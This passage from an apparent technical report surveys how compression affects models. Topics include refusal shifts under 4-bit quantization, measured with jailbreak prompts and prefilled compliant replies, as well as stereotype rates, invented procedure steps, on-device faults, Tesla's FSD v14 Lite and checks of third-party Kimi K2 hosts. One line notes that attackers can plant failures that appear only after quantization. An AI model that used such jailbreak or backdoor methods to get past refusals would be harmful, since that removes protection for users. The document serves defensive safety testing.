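Kadadekar also calculated the correlation between quality and safety scores within each of six models, for 36 pairs of measures. In every pair, the correlation was positive for some models and negative for others. If quality and safety were unrelated, the chance that all six models would show the same sign is 2 in 64, so about 35 of the 36 pairs would still be mixed. The result fits the view that quality is a poor guide to safety, but it doesn't establish that the relationship truly reverses from one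 model to the next.

Von Rad and colleagues found a similar pattern in a larger comparison of 17 combinations of model and compression method on more than 40 datasets. Compressed models that kept more of their performance also tended to keep their truthfulness and their robustness to noisy input, with rank correlations of at least 0.73, but the correlation for safety was −0.04. With only 17 combinations, the true correlation for safety could be anywhere between about −0.5 and +0.45, but even +0.45 would be too weak to justify skipping a safety test.

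Skipping safety tests would also save little time. Kadadekar's safety runs for all 51 combinations took about 35 hours on graphics processors, or about 40 minutes per build. A team should run safety tests alongside quality tests and require each build to pass both.

Kadadekar proposes a screen that takes less work than direct testing and looks at how refusals begin. A well-trained model tends to open refusals with the same few words, and these openings became more varied in the builds that lost refusals. The screen flagged all ten problem builds for direct testing and rated 23 of the 45 builds as low risk. But Kadadekar chose its features and thresholds on the same 45 builds, and the screen still needs the model's replies to harmful requests. It can therefore help decide which builds to test first, but it can't replace direct testing.

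### Separating a real shift from noise

In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) asked whether such changes come from quantization itself or would follow any small disturbance of the weights. The study compared versions of three chat models with 3 to 4 billion weights in two settings. In the first, the tester supplies the opening words of a compliant reply to a harmful request, and the model either continues or backs out. In the second, the model receives a disguised harmful request, known as a jailbreak prompt, and starts its own reply. A judge model then decides whether the reply fulfilled the request.

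Kaya began with mildly quantized 8-bit builds of three models as a control. They predicted text almost exactly as well as the originals, but when the opening words were supplied, the judge's verdict changed for 10 per cent of the prompts in two models and 3 per cent in the third. These changes nearly cancelled out, so the share of harmful replies moved by no more than 1.2 points. A single prompt that the original refused and the quantized model answered is therefore weak evidence of damage. The team has to apply McNemar's test to the net shift and compare that shift with the one in the 8-bit build.

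At 4 bits, the share of harmful requests fulfilled changed in two of the three models, rising in one and falling in the other. The table gives the change in percentage points for each model in the setting where it occurred.

| Build | Qwen2.5-3B, opening words supplied | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit control | +0.7 | −1.3 |
| 4-bit, default method | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| AWQ | +4.8 | +1.0 |
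| GPTQ | faulty build | −5.2 |
| MXFP4, a 4-bit floating-point format | −0.7 | −16.0 |
| Q4_K_M | −1.2 | +2.5 |

The default 4-bit build of Qwen2.5-3B became easier to push into a harmful reply, but its response to disguised requests did not change significantly. The default 4-bit build of Llama-3.2-3B fulfilled fewer disguised requests, with no significant change in how easily it could be pushed into a harmful reply. The third model, Qwen3-4B, did not change significantly in either setting.

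Llama-3.2-3B's refusal rate also rose by 5.7 points on harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, although it refused plain harmless requests no more often than before. A test with only harmful requests would have missed this increase and shown only an improvement in safety.

Kaya also labelled 400 pairs of replies from the three models by hand, without knowing which build had written them. For Qwen2.5-3B, these labels gave a shift of 19.4 points (95 per cent interval 6.0 to 33.4), compared with 6.2 points from the judge's labels. Most of the replies reached the length limit of 128 tokens, roughly a hundred words, and many were cut off just as they began to comply. Kaya tended to count these as harmful, while the judge tended not to. The direction of the shift is therefore more certain than its size. The judge was itself a 4-bit model, so it needs checking just as a compressed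 classifier that filters a product's replies does.

### Random errors of the same size

Quantization adds an error to every weight. To test whether the particular pattern of errors matters, Kaya built models with other errors of the same size. Some had the real errors in shuffled order, some had random noise, and one had the real errors with their signs reversed.

The reversing camera example shows what to expect if the pattern of rounding errors matters. Every error lowered the sum, and together they took it from +0.04 to −0.114. The mirror build would raise it by the same amount, to +0.194. With random signs, the errors would raise the sum as often as they lowered it, so their average effect would be zero.

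Refusal behaved in much the same way.

| Build | Qwen2.5-3B, opening words supplied | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit errors | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Average of six shuffled or random versions | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| Mirror image | −3.0 | +3.7 |

Neither mirror result is statistically significant on its own, but each differs clearly from the real build. Doubling the errors increased the shift, and halving them reduced it. Kaya concludes from this that the specific rounding errors determined the direction of each shift.

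The conclusion is firmer for Qwen2.5-3B than for Llama-3.2-3B, where the three shuffled versions lowered the share of fulfilled requests by 4.8 points on average, nearly half the real effect, and the three with random noise raised it slightly. Six versions show only roughly what errors of that size can do.

A quality check may miss such a shift. With half the real errors, Llama-3.2-3B predicted text about as well as the original, but the rate at which it fulfilled disguised requests was already 5.8 points lower. The number of bits per weight doesn't determine whether the shift occurs either. The AWQ build uses the same number as the default build, but it reproduced the shift in Qwen2.5-3B and not in Llama-3.2-3B.

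Measurements inside the model were no more useful. Researchers have found a direction in a model's activations that is closely tied to refusal. In Kaya's Qwen2.5-3B builds, movement along this direction did not reliably predict how behaviour changed. Kadadekar measured the same direction and three other internal properties, and none separated the dangerous builds from the rest.

Each build has its own rounding errors, and nothing Kaya measured predicts how they affect refusal. A result for one 4-bit build therefore doesn't carry over to another, even for the same model, so the team has to compare the original with the build it will ship. Kaya advises using 8 bits where memory allows, since no 8-bit build shifted significantly after correction for multiple tests. Q4_K_M did well in both studies. It shifted neither of Kaya's two models, and by the judge's count none of Kadadekar's six builds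 moved by more than 3 points, though Kadadekar still rejected one after the full set of safety checks. Q4_K_M is therefore a reasonable build to try first, but the team still has to compare it with the original.

The comparison needs enough prompts. By McNemar's test, a shift stands out from chance when it is larger than about

2 × √(share of prompts whose label changed ÷ number of prompts)

For Qwen2.5-3B at 4 bits, 18 per cent of the labels changed. At that rate, a shift must exceed about 3.6 points to be distinguished from chance with Kaya's 562 prompts. With 100 prompts the threshold would be 8.5 points, and the 6.2-point shift would probably have gone unnoticed.

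### Why audits disagree

Published audits of quantized chat models contradict each other. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) reviews several. One reported that moderate quantization may make a model harder to jailbreak. Another found that quantized models were better at resisting attacks developed on other models, but that direct attacks worked more often. Kaya cites an audit of 66 quantized builds that found that no method was consistently the safest.

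Two studies found different effects from quantizing Llama 3.2 3B. In Kadadekar's study, the AWQ and GPTQ builds refused harmful requests less often than the original, by 21 to 23 percentage points. In Kaya's, the AWQ build behaved like the original, and the GPTQ build fulfilled requests less often, by 5 percentage points.

Both results can be correct. Kadadekar and Kaya made their builds with different tools, so the rounding errors differ even where the format has the same name. Kadadekar's refusal figures come from plain harmful requests, while Kaya's come from disguised ones. The choice of prompt matters even within Kaya's results, where Llama-3.2-3B shifted in one setting but not the other. They also counted refusals differently, and the counts from Kadadekar's two methods could differ by more than the effect they were measuring.

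Some of the disagreement may be noise in audits that had no mildly quantized build as a control. Averaging over models can also hide changes when one model has become less safe and another safer. A reassuring audit is weak evidence about a team's own product unless it tested the same build, software and kind of request.

### Stereotypes in open-ended answers

After quantization, a model can refuse harmful requests as reliably as before and still fail in other ways. *QuantiBias* (Ferrara, 2026) tested versions of Qwen3.6-27B, a model with 27 billion weights, quantized to as low as about 1 bit per weight. At every level of quantization, the model refused 98 per cent of plainly harmful requests and chose the unbiased answer to about 97 per cent of multiple-choice questions about stereotypes. But when Ferrara asked it open-ended questions in eight languages that left room for stereotypes, it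 brought one up in about a quarter of its answers.

Ferrara attributes this difference to decision margins. Safety training rewards refusals directly, so they should have wide margins, while training rarely covers stereotypes in free text. If a choice has a margin m and rounding typically shifts it by σ, the chance that rounding reverses the choice is Φ(−m/σ), where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. Removing one bit roughly doubles σ, which raises this chance from 0.003 to 2.3 per cent if the margin was originally 4σ, and from 16 to 31 per cent if it was originally σ. The explanation is plausible, but Ferrara didn't measure the margins. It also covers only plain requests, since Kaya's disguised requests and supplied openings did change how often a model refused.

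The results are less clear on whether compression causes the stereotypes. They depend on which language model does the judging.

| Judge and test | 4-bit | 2-bit | 1-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related judge, main test | 4.2% | 5.3% | 7.8% |
| Independent judge, main test | 23.8% | 26.7% | 26.6% |
| Related judge, second test | 3.5% | 21.9% | 24.9% |
| Independent judge, second test | 13.5% | 23.0% | 37.6% |

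The related judge belongs to the same model family as the model under test. On the main test, it flagged steadily more stereotypes as compression increased, while the independent judge flagged far more overall but with almost no trend. These figures start at 4 bits, so they don't show that the 16-bit original behaved any better. On the second test, CEB, both judges flagged clearly more stereotypes at 2 bits than at 4. The 1-bit build in that test was a separately made model, so its figure isn't a fair comparison. Ferrara treats the finding that compression increases stereotyping as provisional. There is firmer evidence that a model can score very well on refusal and multiple-choice tests while its open-ended answers contain many stereotypes.

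The flagged answers varied in severity. Ferrara had an independent judge rate, from 0 to 4, 48 answers from the 1-bit build that the related judge had flagged. Thirty-three scored at least 2, which means they stated a generalization about a group, and none scored 4. Ten scored 0, so about a fifth of these flags were false alarms. A team that uses a judge model should read a sample of the flagged answers itself.

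Letting Qwen3.6-27B reason before it answered roughly halved the rate of stereotypes, by the related judge's count. Reasoning made no difference in the 4-bit build of Gemma-4-31B, which produced 18 stereotypes in 480 answers either way. The team should therefore test with the same reasoning setting as the product.

Ferrara also found that a build's name can understate its bits per weight. The "4-bit" Qwen build averaged 5.2 bits per weight and the "2-bit" build averaged 2.8, because some parts of the model stayed at higher precision. Dividing the total size of the stored weights in bits by the number of weights gives the true average.

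### Invented steps in procedures

An agent is a language model that carries out tasks in several steps, often with software tools. If it follows a written procedure, an extra step can do damage even when every sentence reads well. In *Fidelity Is Not Safety*, Kennedy and Kennedy (2026) tested for extra steps using artificial procedures with ten steps and a conditional eleventh. The model was given the right procedure alongside a different one and had to list the steps of the right one. They counted the steps in its answer that did not belong to that procedure.

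One study compared low-rank approximation with pruning in three models of 7 to 8 billion weights. It measured general damage by perplexity, where lower is better, and described a rise of up to 15 per cent as the usual limit for accepting a build.

| Model and method | Perplexity relative to original | Extra invented steps per query (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, mild low-rank | 1.07 | +1.73 (1.08 to 2.42) |
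| Mistral-7B, stronger low-rank | 1.20 | +2.93 (2.15 to 3.75) |
| Mistral-7B, pruned | 1.18 | −0.15 (−0.38 to +0.04) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mild low-rank | 1.09 | +0.06 (0.00 to 0.17) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, stronger low-rank | 1.29 | +1.29 (0.74 to 1.88) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, pruned | 1.29 | +0.07 (0.02 to 0.13) |
| Qwen3-8B, low-rank | 1.17 | +0.21 (0.04 to 0.38) |
| Qwen3-8B, pruned | 1.17 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.00) |

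The clearest warning comes from the mild build of Mistral-7B, which added almost two wrong steps to each list even though its perplexity was well inside the limit. Pruning did more general damage to the same model but added no wrong steps. The paper also counts the Qwen3-8B build as acceptable, although at 1.17 it is just over the stated limit. A perplexity check would have rejected the Llama-3.1-8B build that invented steps. So there is evidence from three models that low-rank compression can cause the problem, but the evidence that a perplexity check can miss it comes mainly from Mistral-7B.

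Kennedy and Kennedy attribute the difference to the shape of the error. The directions that low-rank approximation drops leave errors with a common pattern, while pruning leaves scattered ones. They propose a check that needs no test data, using two numbers calculated from the weights:

- structured share = sum of squares of the error in its eight strongest directions ÷ sum of squares of the whole error
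- relative error = sum of squares of the whole error ÷ sum of squares of the original weights

A build fails if its structured share exceeds 0.7 per cent and its relative error exceeds 1 per cent. This rule classified all six Mistral and Llama builds correctly, but the researchers had chosen the thresholds to fit those six. The structured shares of the two groups are also close, at 0.79 to 0.90 per cent for the low-rank builds and 0.54 to 0.60 per cent for the pruned ones.

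The experiment asked models to list steps, not to carry them out. It counted only steps that occur somewhere in the collection of procedures, so it measured something closer to mixing up procedures than to inventing new ones. The procedures were also artificial, and the absolute numbers would differ for real ones. A team can still copy the method with little effort by giving its own procedures to the original and compressed models and comparing the steps they list. Quantized builds need this test too, since one strongly quantized build in the study also added steps, though in only about one in ten queries.

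### Losses in reasoning and in other languages

Many teams judge quality with multiple-choice questions about facts, but von Rad and colleagues found that compression lowers scores on these questions the least. The table shows Llama-3.1-8B's scores after compression as a percentage of its original scores. Wanda, a pruning method, removed half the weights. SmoothQuant uses 8 bits for weights and activations. Minitron-Width is a distilled model about half the size of the original.

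| Build | Factual knowledge | Reasoning | Following instructions | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWQ, 4-bit | 99.8 | 87.4 | 100.0 | 98.0 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 99.9 | 81.2 | 89.4 | 84.4 |
| SmoothQuant, 8-bit | 97.2 | 87.6 | 96.5 | 101.9 |
| Wanda, 50% pruned | 83.7 | 40.2 | 73.0 | 100.7 |
| Minitron-Width | 95.1 | 61.4 | 44.7 | 84.2 |

The GPTQ build kept nearly all its factual knowledge but lost almost a fifth of its reasoning score and a sixth of its safety score. It solved 19.8 per cent of one set of mathematics problems, down from 30.2 per cent. Von Rad and colleagues suggest that small errors may build up over the many steps a reasoning task needs. The pruned model kept its safety score but lost most of its reasoning score, and an overall average would hide both patterns.

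The damage depended on the model. GPTQ lowered Qwen-2.5-7B's reasoning score by less than 1 per cent, but its safety score again fell by about 13 per cent. The smallest models were damaged most. Quantization lowered the reasoning scores of models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights by up to 30 per cent, and models of this size are the most likely to be used on phones.

English tests can also miss losses in other languages. On a standard knowledge test in English, the GPTQ build of Llama-3.1-8B scored 61.36 per cent, against 61.38 for the original. On a similar test in 14 languages, its score fell from 56.0 to 49.3. Qwen-2.5-7B lost little more than a point on either test. Scores did not consistently fall further in less widely used languages, so a team can't guess which languages are at risk.

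Quantization may also weaken safety more in languages other than English. Al Hakim and colleagues tested models in English, Korean and Arabic, and report that safety weakened more in Korean and Arabic. They suggest that developers often do less safety training in languages other than English, which would leave a smaller safety margin in those languages. The team has to repeat the refusal tests in every language the product supports, or restrict the product to the languages it has tested.

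### Repairs during quantization

If a quantized model fails its safety tests, the team can choose another format or use more bits. Researchers have also tried to protect or restore safety as part of quantization.

Before compressing a chat model, developers often fine-tune it, or train it further on examples of their own task, which can weaken its refusals. *Q-realign* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that restores these refusals while quantizing the model.

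1. The tool runs harmful and harmless requests through the original, still safe model and finds, in each layer, a boundary that separates the two groups of activations.
2. It then quantizes the fine-tuned model and adjusts how it scales and clips the numbers.
3. For harmless requests, it keeps the activations close to those of the fine-tuned model, to preserve its skills.
4. For harmful requests, it pushes the activations away from the harmless side of the boundary, so that the model recognizes them again.

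In the main experiment, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B-Chat on data that contained between 0 and 20 per cent harmful examples. They report that the repair lowered the model's average harmful score, where lower is safer, from 37.3 to 7.6, while accuracy on ordinary questions fell only from 47.9 to 47.2 per cent. The repair took less than 40 minutes on one consumer graphics card.

This is a good result, but it doesn't show that Q-realign can repair a 4-bit build such as Kadadekar's. The refusals had disappeared in fine-tuning, and the default build used 8 bits, where Kaya found little damage from quantization. The repair also left some of the harm in place. With 20 per cent harmful examples, the score was still 11.0 afterwards.

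Al Hakim and colleagues address damage from quantization itself. Their method, Critical Weight Protection, keeps the weights that matter most for safety and fairness at 16 bits and rounds the rest to 4. It measures how sensitive the model's error on safety examples is to each weight, and subtracts a multiple of the weight's importance for ordinary text:

safety score of a weight = sensitivity on safety examples − β × sensitivity on ordinary text

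β sets how strongly the method discounts weights that matter for everything. It calculates a fairness score in the same way, adds the two and protects the weights with the highest totals. If a developer protected 1 per cent of a model with 7 billion weights, the extra precision would take about 0.1 gigabytes. Recording the positions of those weights with 32 bits each would take another 0.28. This is affordable next to the 3.5 gigabytes of the 4-bit model, though mixed precision can also slow down the calculation.

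Al Hakim and colleagues report that the method reduces the loss of safety and fairness without retraining. They state that quantization consistently makes models less fair, but all five quantized versions of Qwen-2.5-7B scored slightly better than the original on one of their main measures, which combines bias with language ability. The method therefore sometimes had little loss of fairness to repair. It also chooses its fairness weights using sentences from StereoSet, which supplies one of the fairness tests, so it may help less with kinds of bias that StereoSet doesn't contain.

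A simpler remedy is to change the calibration data. Pruning tools usually choose which weights to keep by running ordinary web text through the model. von Rad and colleagues used mathematics and science questions instead, and the share of school mathematics problems that a pruned Llama-3.1-8B solved rose from 37 to 55 per cent. The unpruned model solved 77 per cent, so the change recovered a little under half of the loss. The same change did not significantly improve quantized models. It also targets reasoning rather than refusal, and it is not yet known whether calibrating with harmful requests would protect refusals in the same way.

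A method that strengthens refusal may also make the model refuse more harmless requests, so after any repair the team has to repeat the whole comparison, including the harmless prompts. The team should also know where a downloaded build comes from, because attackers can plant failures that appear only after someone quantizes the model.

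## Testing on the hardware and software that will run the model

A compressed model that passes every test on a workstation may still give different answers on the device it is meant for, or give the right ones too late. The model file contains the weights and a description of the calculation, but the chip and the runtime (the software that runs the model) determine how the device carries out that calculation.

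### What can change when the file does not

The device may add numbers in a different order from the workstation, which changes the rounding. On a chat server, the order can change between requests because it depends on how many requests the server processes together. The same request may therefore get a different answer when the server is busy.

Overflow, which happens when a number is too large for its format, does more damage. An 8-bit model multiplies 8-bit numbers and keeps a running total in a larger format. The largest product is 127 × 127 = 16,129. A 16-bit total can hold at most 32,767, so it overflows if three such products are added, since they come to 48,387. On many chips the total then wraps round to 48,387 − 65,536 = −17,149. In a model that detects people, this turns strong evidence that someone is present into strong evidence that no one is. Testing on a workstation that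 uses 32-bit totals won't reveal this fault.

Chips designed for neural networks also support only some operations. If the model needs another one, the runtime may run that step more slowly on the ordinary processor or use an approximation. For example, the sigmoid function turns a score x into a probability, 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ). A common substitute is x ÷ 6 + 0.5, limited to values between 0 and 1. For a score of 2, the sigmoid gives 0.88 and the substitute gives 0.83. If the reversing camera triggers the brakes at 0.85, the car would brake with the workstation version of the model but not with the version that uses the substitute.

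A device can run out of memory during use even if the model's weights fit. A typical chat model with 7 billion weights has 32 layers. For every word fragment in the conversation, it stores two lists of 4,096 16-bit numbers per layer. That is about half a megabyte per fragment, or 2.1 gigabytes for a conversation of 4,096 fragments, on top of 3.5 gigabytes for the 4-bit weights. A test with short prompts would not reveal the problem. In a long conversation, the app might crash or drop the oldest text, which may include the developer's safety instructions.

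The time each answer takes depends on how fast the memory can deliver data as well as how fast the chip can multiply:

time per answer ≥ data moved ÷ memory bandwidth

If the camera model moves 200 megabytes of data per image, processing thirty images a second requires a bandwidth of 6 gigabytes a second. A chip with only 4 gigabytes a second could process at most twenty images a second. Rare delays are also easy to miss in an average processing time. If most images take 25 milliseconds but one in 1,000 takes 500, the average is still under 26. At thirty images a second, the long delay occurs about every 33 seconds, and a car reversing at 10 km/h travels 1.4 metres in that half second.

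Many chips slow down when they get hot, to prevent damage, so models take longer to run. If the camera takes thirty images a second, the model has 33 milliseconds to process each one. A model that needs 25 milliseconds on a cool chip needs 42 when the chip runs at 60 per cent of its speed, so it can't keep up. A five-minute test on a desk can miss this problem because it won't heat the chip as much as an hour in traffic in July.

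### A test procedure for the final device

The team should test on every version of the hardware that customers have, with the rest of the product's software running.

| Step | What to record | What should stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the build | Versions of the model file, conversion tool, runtime and chip | Customers would receive a different combination |
| 2. Run the same inputs on the workstation and the device | Largest difference in any score, changed answers, and the first layer where results differ | A difference above the tolerance, or a changed answer that nobody can explain |
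| 3. Run the labelled test set on the device | Results for each group and condition | Any group misses its limit |
| 4. Measure the time from camera to brake command | Typical time, slowest in 1,000, slowest overall, and skipped images | Any delay longer than the safety analysis allows |
| 5. Run at the highest permitted temperature for the longest expected use | Temperature, speed, power and memory use | The device shuts down, misses its time limit or keeps using more memory |
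| 6. Cause failures on purpose, such as overheating or full memory | What the system does and how quickly it warns the driver | The car continues without valid answers, or the fallback does not start |
| 7. Release to a small group first | Faults, delays and temperatures, compared with cars on the old version | The fault rate exceeds a limit set in advance |

A small release limits the harm from a fault but reveals only common faults. If 1,000 cars run without a failure, the rule of three given earlier excludes only failure rates above about 0.3 per cent. In a fleet of 4 million, that rate would still mean 12,000 failures. The team should also repeat steps 2 to 6 after every runtime update, even if the model file hasn't changed.

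### FSD v14 Lite and its hardware limit

Tesla had to fit a newer driving model onto an older computer. Version 14 of its driver assistance software, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, was written for Hardware 4 (HW4 or AI4). Between 2019 and 2023, Tesla sold 3 to 4 million cars with the older Hardware 3 (HW3 or AI3), according to Stumpf's *Some Owners Say Tesla's New FSD Update Is Causing Their Cars' Computers*. HW3 has 8 gigabytes of memory and about an eighth of HW4's memory bandwidth. These limits kept HW3 cars on version 12.6 for more than a year, according to Electrek's *Tesla FSD v14 Lite tied to rising HW3 computer failures, owners report* (2026). If memory bandwidth alone determined speed, a model that took 20 milliseconds on HW4 would take 160 milliseconds on HW3.

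Tesla therefore distilled the HW4 model into a smaller one, v14 Lite. *Tesla releases FSD V14 Lite for Hardware 3 vehicles* (Alvarez, 2026) quotes Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI software, as saying that the build transfers the driving behaviour to HW3's cameras as well as its computer. *Tesla's FSD Lite Seems To Have A Hard Time Seeing Trees* (Williams) reports that HW3's cameras have 1.2 megapixels and HW4's have 5. With the same field of view, an object 50 metres away would cover about as many pixels on HW3 as one 100 metres away on HW4, so test results from HW4 would not carry over to HW3 even if both cars ran the same network.

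In December 2026, Elon Musk told shareholders that Tesla had expected HW3 to have a third of HW4's bandwidth, but it had only an eighth. Teslarati's *Tesla FSD HW3 owners got the Elon Musk answer they've waited for* (2026) reports that he blamed a bug in a part of the chip that another company had designed. With the intended bandwidth, the 20-millisecond model would have taken 60 milliseconds on HW3. If Musk's account is right, a team that relied on the design figure would have badly underestimated the model's running time, which is a good reason to measure running time on the chip itself.

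### A staged release with missing functions

Tesla released a lighter version of FSD V14 for Hardware 3 cars to the first drivers on 29 June 2026, meeting its announced target. TeslaMagz's *Tesla to launch lighter FSD V14 for hardware 3 by Mid-2026* gave that target as the second quarter of 2026, and in April Elluswamy told investors to expect the release by the end of June. Electrek's *Tesla starts FSD v14 ‘Lite’ rollout to HW3 cars* describes the first drivers as influencers and people with high scores in Tesla's own rating of safe driving. They may supervise the software more carefully than other owners do, so they are not a typical sample. The wide release followed 22 days later, on 21 July.

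At that point only the Model 3 and Model Y had v14 Lite. Teslarati's *Tesla's two defunct flagship models are getting a big upgrade* (2026) suggests that the older Model S and Model X were waiting for their own validation. It also says that the distilled network is about 15 per cent of the original's size, but it gives no source, and the number may have been mistakenly taken from Musk's figure for memory bandwidth, which was also about 15 per cent.

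The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *特斯拉向 HW3 英特尔芯片版老款 Model S/X 推送 FSD v14 Lite* that Model S and X cars with AMD processors began receiving Tesla's FSD v14 Lite software in late September, and those with Intel processors in mid-October. The Intel cars got a later version, v14.3 Lite, without three functions: choosing where to park on arrival, starting FSD from a parked position, and reversing automatically. The Model 3 and Y have all three, even with the HW3 driving computer and an Intel processor, so the processor alone can't explain the difference. Engineers therefore can't assume that a build will behave the same way in every car with the same driving computer.

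All versions of v14 Lite require the driver to watch the road and be ready to take over. Musk said in April that HW3 could not achieve unsupervised driving. Tesla began releasing version 15 on 21 November, and trackers of Tesla's fleet had so far found it only on HW4 cars. IT之家 reported in October that Tesla had ruled out version 15 for HW3, but *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026) says Tesla had not announced a decision. On 3 December, Musk promised that HW3 owners who had bought FSD outright could transfer it to a new car and get a discount. Teslarati notes he gave no amount, start date or conditions.

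### What the overheating reports establish

In early August, owners of HW3 cars reported that their driving computers were overheating after the update. Several posted diagnostic screens showing a fault that the car sets above 90°C, when it makes the driver take over and blocks FSD until the computer cools. Electrek reports readings of 96°C, and Stumpf found claims of up to 102°C. Some owners said their computers had failed completely and that Tesla's service staff had told them they needed new ones.

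These reports don't establish that v14 Lite caused the failures. The same fault had occurred for years, usually because of low coolant, trapped air or a clogged radiator. Torque News had earlier described a Model 3 whose computer regularly reached 99°C and shut down while FSD was on. Tesla has not confirmed a link to the software and did not answer Stumpf's request for comment. Many other owners of similar cars said theirs were working normally.

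Electrek attributes the failures to the new model working the old computer harder and so producing more heat. This is plausible, but the wide release also came in midsummer, and owners watch more closely for faults after an update. Four owners contacted Electrek directly, which is little evidence of how common the problem was. If 400,000 cars had installed the update and one computer in 10,000 normally fails in any two-week period, about 40 would fail in the first two weeks even if the update did no harm.

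Comparing temperatures in the same cars before and after the update, on similar drives in similar weather, would give better evidence. Tesla could also compare failure rates in HW3 cars with and without v14 Lite. The heat test in step 5 should include cars with worn cooling systems, since some HW3 cars are seven years old and a new computer on a test bench would not represent them.

Some accounts claim more than the reports support. OECD's *Tesla FSD v14 Lite Update Causes Overheating and Hardware Failures*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, states that the software directly led to the damage. A language model wrote that assessment, and the entry also notes that some of the hardware problems began before the update. In late August, Electrek's *Watch Tesla FSD v14 Lite drive over a giant log without stopping* said that Tesla had released v14.1 Lite partly to address overheating, but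 cited no statement from Tesla. None of these reports show what tests Tesla ran before the release, so they can't support a claim that it skipped verification.

The same caution applies to two videos from August that show cars failing to stop for obstacles. Both drivers said they were using v14.1 Lite. One car drove over a log at 32 mph on a wet, foggy road. The other did not slow for a fallen tree at night until its driver braked, and he said three more attempts at the same spot ended the same way. If so, the failure is repeatable and would make a good permanent test case.

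This incident is not yet evidence of a new failure mode, because neither Electrek nor Williams reports a test of the HW4 model in the same place. Such a test would also have to separate the effects of distillation and the cameras. Engineers could record the scene with HW4 cameras, reduce the video to HW3's resolution and run both models on it. The smaller model would be the likely cause if only v14 Lite failed to detect the tree, whereas a failure by both models would point to the camera.

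Tesla's own safety figures also don't show whether v14 Lite drives as safely as the HW4 model. Elluswamy said v14 Lite brought "significantly improved safety", but he did not say it was as safe as the HW4 model. Tesla's October safety report gives a figure of 6 million miles per major collision with FSD engaged, which nobody has independently audited. The figure covers twelve months, and v14 Lite was in use for only the last few.

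### One chat model on many hosts

A chat model may run on another company's server. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, publishes the weights of its Kimi K2 models, and outside companies host them and sell access. Customers usually see only the answers, so they have to trust the host's copy of the model and its software. In *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025), Moonshot AI said that K2's performance varied between hosts. Moonshot also sells access, so it benefits if customers distrust its competitors, but it has published its test so that others can repeat it.

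The test examines tool calls, which are structured requests that a chat model sends to other software, for example to search the web. Each call must name a tool and supply its inputs in a set format, or schema. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, the test sends Moonshot's prompts to a host and compares the responses with those of Moonshot's own service. It checks whether each response ended in a tool call and what the call contained.

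vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes what happened when an engineer ran this test, with about 4,000 requests, on vLLM, a popular program for serving language models.

| Result | Moonshot's service | vLLM, first run | vLLM, after repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 1,286 | 248 | 1,325 |
| Calls with schema errors | 0 | 30 | 318 |
| Valid calls | 1,286 | 218 | 1,007 |

In the first run, vLLM produced only 17 per cent as many valid calls as Moonshot's service. The engineer found three faults in how vLLM worked with Kimi's files, which a customer might easily have mistaken for the effects of quantization.

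1. vLLM left out the marker that tells the model to begin its reply. For security, it passed on only settings that Kimi's software listed explicitly, and this one was not on the list. The model often continued the conversation as plain text and made no call.
2. vLLM converted empty messages into a list format. Kimi's prompt template then inserted the programming code for that list into the conversation.
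3. vLLM discarded some usable calls because of their labels. The model sometimes wrote "search:2" where the format required "functions.search:2", often after seeing similar labels earlier in the conversation. Moonshot's service corrects old labels before the model sees them.

Most of the improvement came from repairing the prompts. These repairs did not change the weights, so quantization can't explain the failures they fixed. The article's text gives final counts of 971 valid calls and 316 errors, which differ slightly from those in its table, but valid calls rose more than fourfold by either count.

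Some of the remaining errors were calls to tools that were not listed in the request, such as an image generator mentioned earlier in the conversation. Moonshot's service prevents this with a filter that lets the model name only the listed tools. Its perfect schema score therefore reflects both the model and the filter, and a host with identical weights but no filter could score worse.

After the repairs, vLLM made 85 per cent of the tool calls in the reference results. Random word choice also changes the results, so without a second run of Moonshot's service, it is unclear how much of the remaining gap comes from a fault.

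### How far quantization can be separated from other faults

Two hosts can produce different outputs if they use different settings for randomly choosing each word fragment. Temperature, T, controls how often the model picks less likely fragments, because each fragment's probability is proportional to e^(score ÷ T). A second setting, top-p, limits the choice to the smallest set of most likely fragments whose probabilities add up to at least p.

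Suppose a tool call has 30 fragments, and the model chooses each one from two options, with the right option scoring 5 points more than the wrong one. At a temperature of 1, the right fragment has a probability of 0.9933, so the whole call is correct with a probability of 0.9933³⁰, or 82 per cent. If top-p is 0.95, the software drops the wrong option because the right one's probability already exceeds 0.95, and every call is correct. A host that ignored top-p would therefore get 18 per cent of these calls wrong, even with the same weights.

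In *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, Moonshot AI says that wrong settings caused a significant portion of the unusual benchmark scores users reported after the release of K2 Thinking, a later model. The company now enforces a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 when models of that kind reason on its own service. It also found widespread differences between hosts that needed further explanation, and expanded its test into a set of six tests.

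One test checks that the host applies the settings correctly. Others cover reading text in images, image processing, tool calls and programming. A set of mathematics problems with very long answers is meant to reveal quantization damage and errors in the model's stored working memory, which short tests can miss. Either problem could cause a low score, so the score alone doesn't show which one occurred. Moonshot AI gives its own service's score of 98.4 as a reference and promises to publish a ranking of hosts. The full set of tests took about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics processors each.

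The number of bits is also a poor clue to whether a host has compressed a model further. NVIDIA's *Kimi-K2-Thinking* describes the model as natively 4-bit, so a host that serves it with 4-bit weights may be using exactly what Moonshot released. Extra quantization could cause damage if the host converts those weights to another format or compresses the model's stored working memory.

Someone who controls the server can separate the causes by changing one thing at a time. The most important check is to compare the exact sequence of tokens that reaches the model, since two programs can turn the same conversation into different prompts. The next step is to run the original and quantized weights with the same software, prompts and settings. Suppose the original weights produce valid calls 98 per cent of the time with a correct prompt and 20 per cent with a faulty one, while the quantized weights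 produce them 96 and 19 per cent of the time. Quantization then lowers the rate by one or two percentage points, and the faulty prompt lowers it by nearly 80.

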